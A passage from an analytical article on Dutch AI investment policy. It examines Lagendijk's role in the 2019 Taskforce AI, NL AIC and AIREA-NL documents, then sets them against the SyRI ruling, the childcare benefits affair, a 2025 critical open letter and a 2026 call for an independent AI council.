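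Lagendijk's other reason for spending is European control over AI. He tells Cursor that AI will affect people's lives in any case, so European values should govern how it does so, and "we shouldn't let the US or China call the shots". He says nothing in the article about particular companies, and its warning about dependence on Silicon Valley comes from unnamed scientists.

### How much, and for what?

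The sums come from documents that Lagendijk wrote with others or that organisations close to him published. The first, AINED's *AI voor Nederland* (2018), called for AI to be made a national priority. AINED was a partnership of five organisations, including the ICT top team on which he sat. (Its name is now used by AiNed, a programme that the government's National Growth Fund has financed since 2021.) The next was Taskforce AI's position paper *Algoritmen die werken voor iedereen* ("Algorithms that work for everyone", 2019). Lagendijk represented the top team on the Taskforce, alongside senior people from Philips, IBM, the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize and others.

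The Taskforce's main economic argument is that AI is a "winner-takes-all" technology. A company that trains an algorithm keeps it, and the more people use it, the more feedback the company collects, which improves the algorithm and attracts more users. Latecomers may never catch up. But this argument also implies that a small country has little hope against the US and China, whatever it spends. The Taskforce replies that nobody had yet won in fields such as farming, health care and logistics. That reply is more convincing where the data are local. A Dutch greenhouse company, for example, may know things about growing tomatoes that a larger foreign rival does not.

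The Taskforce presents scenarios for extra public spending of €24 million to €150 million a year. If companies matched the highest figure, the total would be about €2 billion over seven years. Public spending per inhabitant would be about €1.40 a year in the lowest scenario and nearly €9 in the highest. The plans used for comparison put it at about €5 in Germany and €4.50 in France, though Germany had since added half a billion euros. The highest scenario would have more than kept pace with these countries, which fits Lagendijk's wish to lead.

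The action agenda of the Nederlandse AI Coalitie (NL AIC) followed in October 2019. The coalition wanted 400 extra AI researchers at Dutch institutions within three years, ten tested applications, and practical ethical guidelines with broad support. It also wanted a national fund with €2 billion in growth capital for young AI companies, separate from the Taskforce's €2 billion. The agenda doesn't name Lagendijk, and the strategy team he joined was not due to start work until January 2020. His clearest link to the agenda is through the Taskforce, which did the preparatory work for it.

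The Dutch government relied on the coalition for much of the public-private work in its AI plan of the same month. The Ministry of Economic Affairs was to pay about €600,000 a year, half the cost of the coalition's office. The coalition openly listed lobbying for more AI funding among its activities, so the ministry was helping to pay for a campaign to persuade the government to spend more.

### A research agenda with harder questions

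Lagendijk had a larger part in AIREA-NL, the research agenda published on 1 November 2019. He chaired the committee that wrote it, and two weeks later he presented it with Natali Helberger and Maarten de Rijke to the president of NWO, the Dutch research council, according to TU Delft's *First national research agenda for Artificial Intelligence* (2019). But the text is joint work. *Artificial Intelligence Research Agenda for the Netherlands* (van den Bosch, van Dijck and colleagues, 2019) says that its twelve editors wrote the draft together, using contributions from a larger group of experts, and revised it after a public consultation.

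The editors take their five reasons for urgency, including winner-takes-all, from the Taskforce's paper, so the two documents don't support the case independently. The editors add that a government can steer AI towards the public good only if its country helps to develop the technology. That seems too strong, since countries regulate medicines and aircraft they don't make, though they do need people who understand these products.

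Apart from the request for money, AIREA-NL asks more probing questions than the coalition's agenda. Its twelve research questions include how to ensure that everyone benefits from AI and how to stop systems from repeating past injustices. Van den Bosch and colleagues write that any data from which a system learns are biased in some way, because somebody gathered them at a certain moment for a certain purpose. They want researchers to study which forms of automated decision-making society should allow and which it should ban. They also ask what the concentration of economic power "in a few players" means for competition and independent innovation.

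The two agendas also differ on public trust. The coalition wanted the Netherlands to be among the leading European countries in "social acceptance" of AI. The AIREA-NL editors ask how to build systems that "deserve human trust", and note that people can trust a system too much as well as too little. Advertising could raise acceptance of a bad system without making it more deserving of trust. But the coalition included trials with patients, employees and residents in its plan for acceptance, and asked what limits society should set.

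### Fraud detection

The foreword to the coalition's agenda lists drastically better fraud detection and more accurate medical diagnoses among the benefits of AI. It doesn't specify whether banks or the state would be detecting the fraud. Dutch courts were already considering the state's use of such detection.

Dutch authorities used a system called SyRI to combine personal data from different agencies and flag possible benefit and tax fraud. On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. *Een burger is geen dataset* ("A citizen is not a dataset"), a report for the National Ombudsman (Govers, Hanse and colleagues, 2021), points out that SyRI had been aimed mainly at poor neighbourhoods.

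In the childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. Its software gave applicants without Dutch nationality higher risk scores, but harsh rules and officials' decisions also caused much of the harm. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

No comment by Lagendijk on the ruling or the affair is known. His 2019 interviews came before the ruling, so they could not have addressed it. He demanded in Delta that developers prevent the reuse of data for other purposes. That would give him a reason to object to SyRI, which depended on such reuse, but he hasn't publicly made that objection.

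AIREA-NL comes closer. Three months before the ruling, it said that courts, law firms and government bodies increasingly used algorithms for "risk profiling, monitoring citizens and making decisions about them". It described benefits, but also "significant concerns" about fundamental rights, hidden bias and the lack of ways to hold this power to account. It said people should be able to understand and challenge such decisions. Lagendijk was one of its twelve editors.

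Government algorithms can do harm without any machine learning or suspicion of fraud. Govers and colleagues describe a woman who kept receiving traffic fines and road tax bills for cars she didn't own. The real owner had registered them under false details. The authorities' software worked as intended, but on this false data. When it couldn't find him, it searched by name and date of birth for another match and repeatedly selected her. Officials corrected individual mistakes, but the fines came back because nobody dealt with the cause.

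The Ombudsman's team wants a "stop button" in such systems, so that an official can halt the process and have someone look into it. It also wants citizens to be able to raise the alarm. Lagendijk similarly demands that people be able to intervene in AI systems. The team adds that the woman needed the several agencies involved to act as one, a point he has not spelled out for government. A button at the tax authority would not have helped her much if the fines office went on using the same match.

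### Should the public be persuaded or asked?

Lagendijk wants the public to know more about AI. In 2019 he told Delta that a change in how people see AI would "help fuel innovation" and encourage "more conscious development". He said greater awareness of both the benefits and the "confidentiality issues" would nudge countries like the Netherlands to be "less hesitant" and embrace AI development.

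Lagendijk also wants people to hear about the risks, which is to his credit. But he assumes that learning more will make them less hesitant. Someone who learns how much a smart speaker records may become more hesitant, with good reason, and Lagendijk cites no evidence that the opposite is more common. He also doesn't say what should happen if well-informed people still don't want a particular system.

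The Taskforce AI paper, from the same summer, goes further. It calls questions about ethics and privacy fair, but warns that the country will lose social as well as economic benefits if it lets these questions hold AI back or regulates AI strictly. It describes the arrival of AI as inevitable and argues for promoting acceptance from the start. This resembles Lagendijk's warning in Delta about overprotecting data, though nothing shows that he wrote the passage.

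The film *Robin*, from the big-data research route that he represented, is more open: viewers face a dilemma about letting big data pick their career, and they can answer no. But the film isn't a statement by Lagendijk, and it is easier to let people decide about their own careers than about a government's fraud software, which they can't opt out of.

In his quoted remarks, Lagendijk treats the use of AI in general as settled and wants people to influence how it happens. This is closer to seeking public acceptance than to letting the public decide whether to use it. He has also put his name to two texts that are more open about particular uses. AIREA-NL includes the question of what to ban, and the 2022 paper on human control accepts that AI may be unacceptable in some settings. Neither text specifies who should make the final decision.

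### The open letter of December 2025

Six years later, Zaga, Guest and colleagues (2025) wrote an open letter to Dutch politicians, *Thoughtfully Shaping Our Digital Future*, opposing the case for large AI investments. They object to the AI Delta Plan, a position paper by AIC4NL and a study by the state investment company Invest-NL. They write that the plans often rest on "assumptions that lack scientific evidence" and fail to do full justice to public values.

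The letter doesn't mention Lagendijk, and he didn't sign it. AIC4NL, the successor to the coalition he helped to start, began in January 2025, the month after his term on the ICT top team ended. There is no sign that he worked on its position paper.

In the letter, Zaga and colleagues argue that investors and company directors have too much influence on the plans, so a small group may collect the returns while society bears the risks. They also oppose looser rules for AI companies, such as changes to dismissal law and faster permits. DutchNews.nl's *Experts call for billion-euro AI plan to keep NL competitive* (2025) describes a plan, apparently the AI Delta Plan, that includes a "special economic zone" temporarily exempt from some existing rules and a city where companies could widely deploy self-driving cars and delivery drones. The signatories want to end unregulated experiments in public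 spaces. They point out that strong regulation helped make flying safe, and cite the benefits affair as an example of the harm hasty automation can do.

Some of the letter's criticism also applies to the 2019 documents. The signatories complain that words such as "race" and "inevitable" are used to justify rushed decisions, and the Taskforce used both ideas. They want the government to analyse a problem first and only then consider whether technology would help, whereas the Taskforce started from the technology and looked for places to apply it. Other parts of the letter fit less well, since the 2019 coalition planned ethical guidelines and trials with the people affected. The letter's suggestion that AI often falls short of its promises has also become less convincing, given what AI systems could do by late 2026. The question of who profits from public investment remains, and it matters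 more if the technology works.

No reply from AIC4NL or Lagendijk has come to light. The letter's call for a public AI council gained support in January 2026, when more than fifty professors and other experts petitioned for an independent council to advise the government. They were friendlier to business than the letter's signatories and wanted supervised test environments for new products. But they would give individual companies no seats on the council, to avoid conflicts of interest, according to VU Amsterdam's *Broad coalition of experts calls on establishing an independent AI Council* (2026). By contrast, the Nederlandse AI Coalitie in 2019 reserved places on its strategy team for business, and a company with a turnover above €25 million could take part in the coalition for €15,000 a year.
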